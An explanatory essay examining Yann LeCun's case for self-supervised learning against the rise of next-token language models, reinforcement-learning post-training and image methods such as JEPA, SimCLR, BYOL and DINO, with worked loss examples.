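# How self-supervised pretraining came to dominate AI, and what that means for LeCun's thesis

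## What LeCun claimed, and how self-supervised learning works

Self-supervised learning trains a machine-learning model without human labels, because the data already contain the right answers. The training procedure hides part of the data, such as a word in a sentence, a patch of a photograph or the next second of a video, and the model learns to predict the hidden part from the rest. Today's leading language models begin with a long stage of self-supervised learning called pretraining. Developers then adapt the models to particular uses, often by fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller, task-specific dataset.

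Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and was for years chief AI scientist at Facebook (now Meta), argued for self-supervised learning well before it dominated the field. He and his colleague Ishan Misra set out the case in an essay, Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021). The method has since taken over AI, mostly through language models, which LeCun considers a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. This may confirm his thesis in a form he dislikes, or it may show that predicting text was enough and that much of the thesis was unnecessary. Choosing between these readings requires knowing what he claimed, which is hard to tell from the slogans.

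### Labels, rewards and hidden words

In supervised learning, people label every example, marking one photograph as a car and another as a plane. This works well where labels are plentiful, but nobody can label everything. In reinforcement learning, the model acts and receives a reward for good outcomes. This requires no labels, but it takes a great many attempts, which is practical in a simulator but not in a real car. LeCun's *Energy-Based Approaches To Representation Learning* (2019) reports that a system needed the equivalent of 83 hours of play to reach a level on Atari games that people reach in 15 minutes, and that DeepMind's StarCraft player needed 200 years' worth.

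Self-supervised learning works much like supervised learning. In both, the model gets an input and is penalized for missing the correct answer. They differ only in where that answer comes from. LeCun and Misra dropped the older term "unsupervised learning" because it wrongly suggests that the model gets no feedback.

Their example is the sentence "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna." A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; whole words will do here. For the first blank, the model computes a raw score s(w) for every word w in its vocabulary. A final step, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

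p(w) = exp(s(w)) / Σ exp(s(v)), where the sum runs over every word v in the vocabulary.

All the probabilities are positive and they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives "lion" 0.5, "cheetah" 0.3 and all other words together 0.2. If the hidden word is "cheetah", the loss (the number that training is meant to reduce) is −ln 0.3 = 1.20. If it is "lion", the loss is −ln 0.5 = 0.69. Training then adjusts each word's score using the slope of the loss with respect to that score. This slope is the word's probability, minus 1 if the word is correct. When the hidden word is "cheetah", training pushes the score for "cheetah" up with strength 0.7, the score for "lion" down with strength 0.5, and the scores for the other words down with a combined strength of 0.2.

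The model assigns a probability to each possible word, so it doesn't have to choose between "lion" and "cheetah". If "lion" fills such blanks half the time and "cheetah" three times in ten, the model minimizes its average loss by giving them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3. If it gave "lion" a probability of 1, its loss would be infinite the first time the answer was "cheetah".

LeCun himself pointed out a flaw in this version of the scheme in an interview about the essay, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. When there are two blanks, the model scores each one separately, but the right prey depends on the predator, since lions attack bigger animals than cheetahs do. Next-token prediction, in which a model predicts each token from the tokens before it, avoids this problem because the predator is already in the text when the model predicts the prey.

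### The cake

LeCun's best-known argument for self-supervised learning is about quantity. At NIPS 2016, a leading machine-learning conference, he said, "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning", with supervised learning as the icing and reinforcement learning as the cherry. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) records the remark and LeCun's replacement of "unsupervised" with "self-supervised" in February 2019.

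The proportions come from an estimate of how much information the model receives per example. LeCun (2017), in *A Path to AI*, put it as follows:

| Kind of learning | Part of the cake | What the model predicts | Information per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement | Cherry | An occasional reward | A few bits, for some examples |
| Supervised | Icing | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits |
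| Self-supervised | Cake | Any hidden part of the input, such as future video frames | Millions of bits |

The figure for labels is easy to check. Bengio, LeCun and Hinton note in their Turing lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, that a label for one of N categories conveys at most log2(N) bits on average. The usual version of ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 categories, so the limit is just under 10 bits per picture.

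In his slides, LeCun explains why volume matters by quoting an argument from Geoffrey Hinton, another of the three laureates. The brain has about 10^14 synapses and a life lasts about 10^9 seconds, so setting all those connections takes around 10^5 constraints per second. Only the senses, not a teacher, can deliver data that fast, so Hinton concludes that most learning must come from raw perception.

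This is suggestive, but the number of bits doesn't measure how much knowledge they contain. Most of the bits in a video describe details such as flickering leaves and sensor noise, and LeCun conceded in the same slides that "these are unreliable bits". Reinforcement-learning researchers had a different objection. DeepMind answered with a picture of a cake covered in cherries, which Pieter Abbeel of UC Berkeley showed at the same conference a year later to argue that rewards need not be rare. In a technique called Hindsight Experience Replay, the learner treats whatever happened as if it had been the goal, so it can learn even from failed attempts.

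The estimate also fits text badly. If a tenth of the words in a 1,000-word passage are hidden and the vocabulary holds 100,000 words, all figures LeCun has used, each hidden word carries at most log2(100,000), or 16.6 bits. The passage then yields at most about 1,700 bits, which is in the range he gave for the icing. His figure of millions of bits was for video, and in the podcast interview he said that nobody had yet really succeeded in training from video. Text was a good choice because it offered an enormous supply of examples that needed no labelling, though that is not quite the cake analogy's reason, which was the number of bits in each example.

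### The essay of March 2021

In the essay, LeCun and Misra ask why people need so much less training than AI systems. A person learns to drive in about 20 hours, while systems trained on thousands of hours of human driving still could not do it reliably. Small children recognise any cow after seeing a few drawings, while a supervised classifier may fail on a cow lying on a beach. LeCun and Misra's answer is that people already have background knowledge of how objects move and persist, which they learned as babies, largely by watching. Their "working hypothesis" is that such knowledge, or common sense, makes up the bulk of intelligence in humans and animals.

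The essay uses the phrase "dark matter" in two ways. Its subtitle, "The dark matter of intelligence", refers to self-supervised learning. In the text, "the dark matter of artificial intelligence" is common sense, the large thing that everyone relies on and nobody has managed to build, and self-supervised learning is only a proposed way of achieving it. LeCun had applied the phrase to the method as early as his 2017 slides, and *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (2023) also uses it that way. The difference matters because the method can succeed enormously without producing common sense.

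The essay's claims are also more modest than their reputation. LeCun and Misra call self-supervised learning "one of the most promising ways" to build background knowledge and "approximate a form of common sense". Near the end they call it "one step on the path to human-level intelligence", with many more to follow. In the podcast interview LeCun called it "our best shot at the moment" and said it was unclear whether it would lead to human-level intelligence or only to a cat's.

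The two draw their evidence mainly from language. They credit word2vec, which learned embeddings for words (an embedding is a list of numbers a model uses to represent something), and BERT, which learned by filling in hidden words. They do not mention GPT, the line of next-token predictors that led to ChatGPT, although GPT-3 had appeared the year before.

### Three claims

The essay and LeCun's talks of the period add up to a thesis with three parts:

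1. Most of what a capable system knows must come from self-supervision, not from labels or rewards.
2. Self-supervision yields something like common sense.
3. Images and video need a different method from text, because nobody can list and score possible frames as a model scores words.

One of these claims can be true without the others. Language models could support the claim about where knowledge comes from without settling the dispute about common sense or providing any evidence about video.

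**Where knowledge comes from.** In 2020, VentureBeat reported LeCun as saying that most of what humans and animals learn is "in a self-supervised mode, not a reinforcement mode". *Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, 2021) added that scaling up supervised or reinforcement learning would not lead to human-level AI. The claim gains support if pretraining supplies a system's broad knowledge and comparatively few labels or rewards are enough to direct it, and more support if the same labels and rewards achieve little without pretraining. A system that acquired comparable breadth from rewards alone, outside the closed world of a game, would be strong evidence against it.

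LeCun's claim is harder to judge against a system that pretrains on text and then gains much of its ability through reward. Such a system might learn what a proof looks like from text but learn how to find one only from reward. LeCun's claim was about background knowledge, so skills learned later refute it only if they do not depend on that knowledge. But if most of a system's usefulness came from reward, the claim would be much less interesting, even though it would still be true.

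The savanna sentence is meant to show how prediction could produce common sense. To fill the blanks, LeCun and Misra write, the system "must learn" that lions and cheetahs chase antelope or wildebeest, while cats chase mice in kitchens. "Must" is too strong. A model could do fairly well on this sentence by learning that "lion" and "savanna" often occur together, without understanding what chasing is. The hope is that over billions of sentences such shortcuts stop being enough, and the easiest way to keep reducing the loss is to represent how the world works. That may well be right, but it has to be tested.

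LeCun's claim needs a test that could prove it wrong. His 2017 slides define common sense as "the ability to fill in the blanks", and a model trained to fill in blanks meets that definition almost automatically. An example in the slides makes a better test: "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too large/small". The choice between "large" and "small" changes what "it" refers to, and the grammar doesn't show which object is meant. The claim would gain support if a model solved many such problems in situations unlike those in its training data. It would lose support if the model failed when someone reworded the questions, or if it needed labelled examples for each new kind of case. Even good results on written problems wouldn't show whether the model could deal with real objects.

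### Why images might need another method

The third claim starts from the fact that the world is only partly predictable, which LeCun called the main technical difficulty in the abstract of his 2016 NeurIPS keynote, *Predictive Learning*. A video clip, for example, has many plausible continuations. Suppose a pixel in the next frame is equally likely to be black (0) or white (1), and the model must output one number, with the squared error as its loss. Guessing either extreme gives an average loss of 0.5, while guessing 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25, so the model learns to output grey. Over a whole frame, the result is a blur, the average of all the possible futures.

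When a model predicts text, a softmax can represent its uncertainty by giving every candidate its own probability. Images have too many candidates for this. A grey-scale patch of just 16 by 16 pixels, with 256 levels of brightness, can take more than 10^600 forms. LeCun and Misra concluded that researchers did not know how to represent this uncertainty efficiently and "may never" be able to.

A good reply to this is that nobody can list all possible sentences either, since a vocabulary of 100,000 words allows 10^100 strings of twenty words. Language models manage because they score one word at a time, and a model could try the same with images by cutting them into pieces and turning the pieces into tokens. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun says that people have tried this and that "it doesn't work that well", because a video contains so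 many details that the earlier frames don't determine. This is a different argument from the one about listing, and I think a stronger one, because even a perfect distribution over pixels might be a bad use of a model's capacity.

In his 2021 slides, LeCun gives the remedy as "no reconstruction, joint embedding". Joint embedding means training a model to give related inputs similar embeddings, without reconstructing either input. Two views of the same thing, such as two crops of one photograph, each pass through the same network or a near copy of it. The loss is the distance between the two embeddings. If the crops differ in colour and framing but both show a car, the network can reduce the loss by encoding the car and ignoring the differences. This only loosely fits the idea of predicting a hidden part, because the model sees both views, but the pairing still comes from the data rather than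 from a person.

A network can reduce the loss more easily by giving every image the same embedding, which makes the distance zero for every pair. This is called collapse, and it leaves the model useless despite its perfect score. Predicting words doesn't carry this risk because the hidden word is fixed in advance, whereas a joint-embedding model produces both sides of the comparison. Contrastive methods such as SimCLR prevent collapse by also pushing apart the embeddings of different images, which takes a lot of computation because images can differ in so many ways. Other methods, such as BYOL, don't use pairs of different images and instead make the two networks slightly different. LeCun acknowledged in his slides that it was "not clear why they don't collapse".

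In 2022 LeCun proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which brings prediction back. The model predicts the embedding of the missing part instead of the part itself. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (2023) describes a version for photographs. One network encodes a visible block of the image. A second network encodes the whole image, and its embeddings of several other blocks, usually four, serve as targets. A predictor receives the visible block's embedding and the position of each target block, and the loss is the squared distance between its predictions and the targets. If a tree fills a missing block, the target embedding can in principle represent "tree" without the position of every leaf.

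JEPA can also collapse. The photograph version guards against this by making the second network's weights a moving average of the first's. *Var-JEPA* (2026) points out that such safeguards help in practice but don't remove the constant solution, which still has zero loss. In October 2026, De Melo Costa, Ahn and colleagues still described the usual safeguards as rules of thumb in *Drive vs. Decay*, where they offered a theory of why they work and tested it on more than 800 configurations of a JEPA for tabular data. *Var-JEPA* also disputes LeCun's sharp distinction between JEPA and generative methods, which predict the data itself. It recasts JEPA as a generative model whose loss discourages collapse without added safeguards.

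Comparing what models learn from images and video would settle the matter. The claim is supported if joint embedding and JEPA keep producing more useful embeddings than pixel or token prediction, given similar data and computing power, and weakened if plain masked prediction, BERT's recipe applied to patches, catches up. Sharp generated pictures are weaker evidence, since a model may produce them and still have embeddings that are little use for recognising anything. The essay said only that a solution might never come, but LeCun (2024) went further in *Objective-Driven AI*, stating flatly that generative prediction "only works for text and other discrete modalities".

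LeCun had not expected self-supervised learning to succeed most with text. He told Manyika that he had spent at least ten years working on video prediction because he believed that "if we can do video, we can do everything", and that he was surprised such a simple form of prediction worked so well on words.

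## Text: word2vec, BERT and GPT

Researchers applied self-supervised learning to text on a large scale years before they could do so with video. Between 2013 and 2020 they built word2vec, BERT and GPT, three influential kinds of model, each trained to predict a different hidden part of the text. LeCun and Misra cited word2vec and BERT, but GPT became the dominant kind.

### Word2vec

Word2vec learns one embedding for every word in its vocabulary. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, by Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues at Google (2013), presented two versions. One hides a word and predicts it from the four words before it and the four after. The other, skip-gram, takes one word and predicts the words around it. Neither has the hidden layer that made earlier networks slow, so the team could train on 6 billion words of news.

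For a text of T words and a window of c words on each side, skip-gram training maximizes

(1/T) Σₜ Σⱼ log p(wₜ₊ⱼ | wₜ), where j runs from −c to c, leaving out 0.

Computing p with a softmax means scoring the whole vocabulary for every prediction, and vocabularies ran from 100,000 words to 10 million. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, substituted an easier task, negative sampling. The model gets one real neighbour and k random words, and learns to tell the real one from the others. For each pair of neighbours it maximizes

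log σ(u · v) + Σ log σ(−uₙ · v), where the sum runs over the k random words.

Here v is the vector of the middle word, u that of the real neighbour and uₙ that of a random word. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the middle word is "lion", the real neighbour "savanna" scores 2 and a random word, "invoice", scores −1. The model gives "savanna" a 0.88 chance of being a real neighbour and "invoice" a 0.27 chance. Training pushes the first score up with strength 0.12 and the second down with strength 0.27. Two to five random words are enough when the dataset is large.

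Without the random words, the model could get arbitrarily close to a perfect score by giving every word the same long vector. This kind of collapse was later a problem in joint-embedding models of images. In this form, word2vec was already a contrastive method.

The first paper's team tested the embeddings with 19,544 analogy questions, such as "France is to Paris as Germany is to what?" To answer this one, they subtracted the embedding of "France" from that of "Paris", added that of "Germany" and found the nearest word not already in the question. Only an exact match counted, so a synonym was wrong. The best skip-gram model got 65.6% right, though its training text had no labels for relationships such as country and capital.

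Given the example pair Japan and sushi, a smaller model matched Germany with bratwurst and the USA with pizza, but France with tapas. For uranium's chemical symbol, it returned "plutonium". Such errors are unsurprising in a model that learns only which words appear near each other.

Word2vec also gives a word the same embedding in every sentence, so "bank" has the same embedding whether it means a river bank or a savings bank. Anyone who wanted to classify sentences or answer questions still had to train another model on labelled data, with the embeddings as its input.

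### BERT

Two systems released in 2018 dealt with this by pretraining a whole network instead of a list of word vectors. Both used the transformer, a type of network that computes each token's embedding from other tokens in the same text. OpenAI's GPT came first and used only the tokens before each one. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) argued in *BERT* that this was a handicap, because a word's meaning often depends on what follows. But a network that uses text from both directions also has access to the word it is supposed to predict, so they hid that word.

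BERT's training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random for the model to predict. It replaces 80% of these with a marker that stands for a blank, replaces 10% with a random token and leaves 10% unchanged. "My dog is hairy" might become "my dog is apple", and the model must still predict "hairy". The procedure doesn't blank every chosen token because the marker never appears after pretraining. Because any token might be wrong, the model also has to maintain a useful embedding for every token. As a second task, BERT learned to judge whether one passage followed another. It was trained on 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia.

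Fine-tuning then adds one output layer and adjusts the entire network on labelled examples of a single task. Pretraining took four days on a cluster of Google's specialised chips, while each fine-tuning result took at most an hour on one Cloud TPU, a small unit of the same hardware.

BERT's headline result was a score of 80.5 on GLUE, a collection of language tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. GPT scored 72.8. BERT was larger and had read about four times as much text, so Devlin and colleagues also trained a left-to-right model on BERT's data at the size of the smaller BERT. Seeing the words on both sides clearly helped, though how much depended on the task. On a reading test that asks for the passage that answers a question, the left-to-right model scored 77.8 and the masked model 87.9. On sentence inference, the gap was under two points.

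BERT supports the first part of LeCun's thesis, that most knowledge must come from self-supervision. On a GLUE task with only 2,500 labelled examples, the larger BERT scored 70.1, compared with 61.7 for the best earlier system that Devlin and colleagues listed. But every new task still needed its own labels and its own copy of the model.

### GPT

Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced the first GPT in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. It hides everything after a given point in the text and predicts the next token. Training maximizes the sum of log p(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁) over the text, where k is the number of earlier tokens the model can use. The training data were more than 7,000 unpublished books, many of them fantasy and romance. Like BERT, the model needed fine-tuning for each task, and it set new records on 9 of the 12 tasks the team tried.

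OpenAI then tried dropping the fine-tuning. GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), got its instructions only through the text it was continuing. It did poorly, correctly answering 4% of the questions in a set called Natural Questions. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, kept the method but made the model over a hundred times larger. That model, GPT-3, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages.

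To give GPT-3 a task, the user writes a few solved examples, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved one, and the model continues the text. Its parameters do not change, so whatever it picks up from the examples disappears with the prompt. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly with no examples and 71.2% with several. T5, a fine-tuned model, had scored 50.1% without looking anything up, or 60.5% with extra pretraining designed for question answering.

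Another test, LAMBADA, shows what the examples contribute. The model must predict the last word of a passage, but it can't tell that the passage should end there, so it also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. A few examples in fill-in-the-blank form raised accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4%, though a single example lowered it to 72.5%. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from its prompt or only recognises one from its training, but recognition seems enough to explain the LAMBADA results.

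GPT-3 scored 29.9% on Natural Questions, below the 36.6% of a fine-tuned T5, and it did badly on some tests of reading and inference. A bug had also left some test questions in the training data, although Brown and colleagues found little effect on most scores. Even so, the TriviaQA result is strong evidence for LeCun's claim about where knowledge comes from, because the model learned the facts by predicting text and the examples only showed what kind of answer was wanted.

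### Why next-token prediction won

A 1,000-token text gives a next-token model 999 predictions to learn from, one for every token but the first. BERT gets about 150 from the same text. Hiding more tokens would give BERT more predictions but less context for making them.

A next-token model also writes. Multiplying its predictions together gives the probability of an entire text:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

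GPT generates text by sampling a token, adding it to the end and repeating, whereas BERT fills gaps in mostly complete text. Since almost any task can be written as a text to continue, a model that generates text can attempt it without a new output layer or a labelled dataset, which made task-specific training optional.

If the number of predictions were the main reason, next-token models should also learn better embeddings from the same text. Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, tested this with 38 models of up to 1 billion parameters, all with the same architecture and training text. They fine-tuned the models on 12 datasets in more than 15,000 runs, during which every model could use the text on both sides of each token.

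Masked prediction generally did better than next-token prediction. Its lead was largest in question answering and clear in classifying sentences. In document search, the gap was small and shrank as models grew. Next-token prediction did as well or better at labelling individual words, such as picking out names.

Next-token models learned faster at first, leading in question answering and sentence classification for roughly the first 10,000 of 42,000 training steps. Masked models then caught up and usually passed them. More predictions per text therefore seem to speed up learning without improving the final result. The best recipe used next-token training for the first quarter of the steps and masking for the rest, which beat masking alone for the same total number of steps.

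So masking still makes sense for models of modest size used for reading tasks, such as sorting documents or finding answers in them. The experiment did not cover models larger than 1 billion parameters, and it did not test writing. Next-token prediction has its decisive advantage in writing, because a single model that writes can replace many models fine-tuned for separate reading tasks.

### How developers train a model in 2026

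Pretraining by next-token prediction is still the first stage. The resulting model continues text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Developers therefore fine-tune it on examples of requests with good responses, a step called instruction tuning. According to *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026), this step typically uses the same next-token loss as pretraining. But someone has chosen the responses for the model to imitate, which makes them labels in LeCun's sense.

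Reinforcement learning comes last. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes two kinds. One bases the reward on human preferences between responses. The other bases it on whether an answer is correct, which suits mathematics and programming because a computer can often check the result.

GRPO, a common algorithm for the second kind, has the model answer the same question many times. Suppose it writes eight solutions to a mathematics problem and two are right. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. In a simplified version of the algorithm, training makes every token of the two right solutions more likely, with weight 0.75, and every token of the six wrong ones less likely, with weight 0.25. The model learns from text it wrote, so it doesn't need example solutions.

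### The share of reinforcement learning

If LeCun's cake were a budget, reinforcement learning would get a very small share. That was still about right in June 2025, when *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, by the industry analysts SemiAnalysis, described spending on it as generally small compared with pretraining. The share has grown since, but the leading closed labs do not seem to have published a breakdown. The best figures are for Olmo 3, an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts its costs stage by stage. The marketing agency Digital Applied has published second-hand figures for Composer, the software company Cursor's coding models. The most recent, in Digital Applied (2026), is an estimate by another company, DataCamp.

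| Model | Share of compute | What the share covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B Think, final run | About 8% | Preference training and reinforcement learning | Calculated from Morrison and colleagues |
| All Olmo 3 models, with experiments and failed runs | About 17% | Reinforcement learning | Morrison and colleagues |
| Composer 1.5 | More than 50% | All post-training (everything after pretraining) | Digital Applied |
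| Composer 2.5 | About 85% | Cursor's own post-training work | Digital Applied |

The Olmo share doubles in the second row because reinforcement learning takes so much trial and error. Experiments and failed runs made up over 90% of its compute, against 68.5% for pretraining. The Composer figures describe specialised coding models, and the highest may overstate the role of reward. Composer 2.5 starts from Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese lab Moonshot had already pretrained. Rush explains in *A technical report on Composer 2* that Cursor began the previous version by pretraining the same base further on code. If the 85% includes a similar stage, part of it is next-token prediction.

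These stages clearly improve the models. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning added 8 to 13 points on tests of following instructions and 5 or 6 on complex reasoning, compared with the stage before it. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on a single pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from post-training alone. This is strong evidence for the value of reward, but all of that progress also relied on one round of pretraining.

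Compute is a poor measure of where a model's knowledge comes from. Reinforcement learning may need so much compute because each attempt reveals so little. A model that writes a million tokens attempting a task and then learns only whether it succeeded gains at most one bit of information. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, estimates that on such tasks reinforcement learning yields about a millionth as much information as pretraining for the same compute. On that estimate, even a model that used 85% of its compute for reinforcement learning would get only about six millionths as much information from it as from pretraining.

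This restores the cake analogy's proportions but, like the analogy, ignores how useful each bit is. One bit confirming that a proof works may be more useful than any number of bits about the wording of forum posts.

### The case for experience

The most direct challenge to LeCun's first claim comes from David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that human data is running out as a source of progress in mathematics, coding and science. Most of the high-quality text has been used or soon will be, and it doesn't contain theorems that nobody has discovered. An agent trained to imitate people may also inherit their mistakes. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent trained on the experts of 5,000 years ago might explain physics in terms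 of spirits. They expect data from agents' own experience to "dwarf" the human data in today's systems.

Their best example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more through reinforcement learning, with a program checking its work. Reinforcement learning therefore produced about a thousand proofs for every human one, so in this field it was more than the cherry on LeCun's cake, at least by volume.

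The usual reply is that reinforcement learning works only on a pretrained model. Reward can strengthen a good answer only if the model sometimes produces one. A network with random weights, choosing among 100,000 tokens, would produce a particular 20-token answer once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment on this trade-off. The researchers fixed a total compute budget, stopped pretraining at different points and used the rest for reinforcement learning. With small budgets, it was best to use nearly all the compute for pretraining, because extra reinforcement learning did not make up for a weaker start. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% for a model of 20 million parameters. A result from such a small model is weak evidence about the right share for a leading one, but it supports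 both the claim that pretraining has to come first and the claim that reward deserves more of the budget after that. Cursor's experience with Composer 2 is consistent with this, as Rush reports that lower pretraining loss led to better results from reinforcement learning.

"Only" is too strong, however, because DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go from self-play, without human games. This worked because even random play produces some wins and losses, which provide a reward to learn from at the start. Open-ended problems rarely do. Silver and Sutton write that agents of this kind never moved from simulations to open-ended problems, and that human data supplied the missing generality. Their account therefore supports LeCun on how AI got its background knowledge, even if they are right about where new discoveries will come from.

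Silver and Sutton also disagree with LeCun about the future less than the word "experience" implies, since an agent can learn from experience without reward. They suggest that agents build a world model, which predicts the consequences of their actions, and correct it as results come in. Apart from predicting the reward, this is self-supervised learning on data the agent collects itself. The two sides still disagree about whether such an agent would learn more from its predictions or from its rewards, and the compute figures for today's language models cannot settle this.

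## Images: SimCLR, BYOL, DINO and masked autoencoders

In 2020, GPT-3 was learning from unlabelled text, but most image models were still pretrained on labelled photographs. Developers trained a network to recognise ImageNet's 1,000 categories, then fine-tuned it for another task. Over the next two years, four methods showed how much a network could learn from the same photographs without the labels. SimCLR, BYOL and DINO use joint embedding, which LeCun favours for images. Masked autoencoders predict missing pixels, which, by his account, should work badly.

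Researchers score such models with two tests. In a linear probe, they freeze the pretrained network and train only a linear classifier on its embeddings, using ImageNet's labels. In fine-tuning, they adjust the whole network. Fine-tuning usually gives higher scores, so results from the two tests can't be compared with each other.

### SimCLR

Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, presented SimCLR, a contrastive method from Google. Training takes a batch of N photographs and makes two views of each by cropping it at random, distorting its colours and blurring it. The network gives every view an embedding, which a small extra network compresses to 128 numbers. For each view, the model must then pick out the other view of the same photograph from the rest of the batch. The loss for views i and j of one photograph is

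ℓ = −log [ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) / Σ exp(sᵢₖ/τ) ], where the sum runs over every view k except i.

Here s is the cosine similarity of two compressed embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity count.

Suppose the batch has only two photographs, so each view has one partner and two negative examples. The similarity is 0.9 for the partner and 0.1 for each negative, and the temperature is 0.5. The partner contributes exp(1.8) = 6.05 and each negative exp(0.2) = 1.22. The model gives the partner a probability of 6.05/8.49 = 0.71, and the loss is −ln 0.71 = 0.34. If the network collapsed, the negatives would be as similar to the view as its partner, so all three would get a probability of a third and the loss would rise to 1.10.

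Real batches are much larger. With 4,096 photographs, each view has 8,190 negatives.

SimCLR depends heavily on the choice of distortions. Two crops of one photograph usually have similar colours, so without colour distortion the network can match them by colour and learn little about what they show. Chen and colleagues had to notice this shortcut and use colour distortion to block it. Although SimCLR needs no labels, someone still has to decide which differences between images are unimportant.

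In a linear probe, SimCLR scored 69.3% with ResNet-50, a standard network, against 76.5% for the same network trained with labels. It matched the 76.5% only with a version four times as wide. When labels were scarce, SimCLR did much better than training on labels alone. After fine-tuning on 1% of ImageNet's labels, about 13 per category, the pretrained ResNet-50 included the correct category in its top five predictions 75.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for a ResNet-50 trained only on those labels.

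### BYOL

DeepMind's BYOL drops negative examples. In *Bootstrap Your Own Latent*, Grill, Strub and colleagues (2020) gave two networks, called online and target, different views of the same photograph. A small predictor, attached only to the online network, is trained to predict the target network's embedding. The loss is 2 − 2s, where s is the cosine similarity between the prediction and that embedding.

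Training adjusts the online network and the predictor to reduce this loss, but never the target network. The target's weights ξ simply follow the online weights θ:

ξ ← τξ + (1 − τ)θ

Here τ is a decay rate, not a temperature. It starts at 0.996, so at first each step moves the target 0.4% of the way towards the online network.

The idea for BYOL came from an experiment in which Grill and colleagues trained one network to predict the outputs of another that had random weights. The random network scored only 1.4% in a linear probe, but the network trained to predict its outputs scored 18.8%. If predicting a bad target produces a better network, that network can become the next target, and the step can be repeated.

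Why BYOL doesn't collapse is less obvious, but it needs both the predictor and the slow target. In shorter runs, the full method scored 72.5%. It scored 0.2% without the predictor and 0.3% with a target that copied the online network at every step, both close to the 0.1% expected from guessing.

Grill and colleagues suggest that BYOL avoids collapse because the online network gains nothing from it. The best possible predictor outputs the average of the target embeddings that go with a given online embedding, so the remaining error is the spread of the targets around that average. If the online network throws information away, that spread grows or at best stays the same. The target network could reduce the error by collapsing, but training never pushes it to. On this account, the target has to move slowly so that the predictor can keep up. This remains a hypothesis, but in support of it, they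 found that they could remove the slow target and still score 66.5% if the predictor learned faster.

BYOL scored 74.3% in a linear probe with ResNet-50 and 79.6% with a larger network. It also depended less than SimCLR on the choice of distortions. With random crops alone, BYOL lost 13.1 points and SimCLR lost 27.6. But Grill and colleagues acknowledged that BYOL would need new distortions suited to sound, video or text, and that designing them might take considerable expertise. This fits poorly with LeCun's thesis that a system should learn what matters in the world by observing it.

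### DINO

DINO came from Facebook, and Misra was one of its inventors. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (Caron, Touvron et al., 2021) applied it mainly to the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats them as tokens. A student network learns to match a teacher network, whose weights are a moving average of the student's. Both networks sort images into many unnamed categories, and the student's loss is −Σ Pₜ log Pₛ, where Pₜ and Pₛ are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to each category. The teacher gets only large crops of an image, while the student also gets small ones. For example, given a crop of a dog's ear, the student has to predict the teacher's output for a crop that shows most of the dog.

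This system can collapse by putting every image in the same category or by giving all categories equal probability. DINO uses a separate safeguard against each. Suppose there are three categories, and the teacher's average scores over recent images are 4, 1 and 1. A new photograph scores 4, 1.2 and 1. The first category would win, as it would for nearly every image. Centring subtracts the averages, which leaves 0, 0.2 and 0, so the second category leads. But an ordinary softmax would give it a probability of only 0.38, close to an even split. Sharpening first divides the scores by a low temperature. At DINO's starting temperature of 0.04, the second category gets a probability of 0.99. When Caron and colleagues removed either step, the model collapsed.

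DINO scored 75.3% in a linear probe with ResNet-50, and 80.1% with a vision transformer that used small patches.

DINO's most striking result was that it learned to pick out objects without being trained to do so. A transformer's attention weights measure how much each patch contributes to the embedding of the image. Caron and colleagues kept the patches that together received 60% of the attention and compared them with the true outlines of objects in a standard test set. The overlap was 45.9%, compared with 27.3% for the same network trained with labels and 22.0% for one with random weights. A network trained with labels may be able to recognise a boat from the water alone, which could explain why it attends less closely to objects.

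This is weak evidence for LeCun's claim that self-supervision leads to something like common sense, since dividing a scene into objects is part of what babies learn. An overlap of 45.9% means the outlines are rough, and finding an object in a photograph doesn't show that a model knows the object still exists when something hides it.

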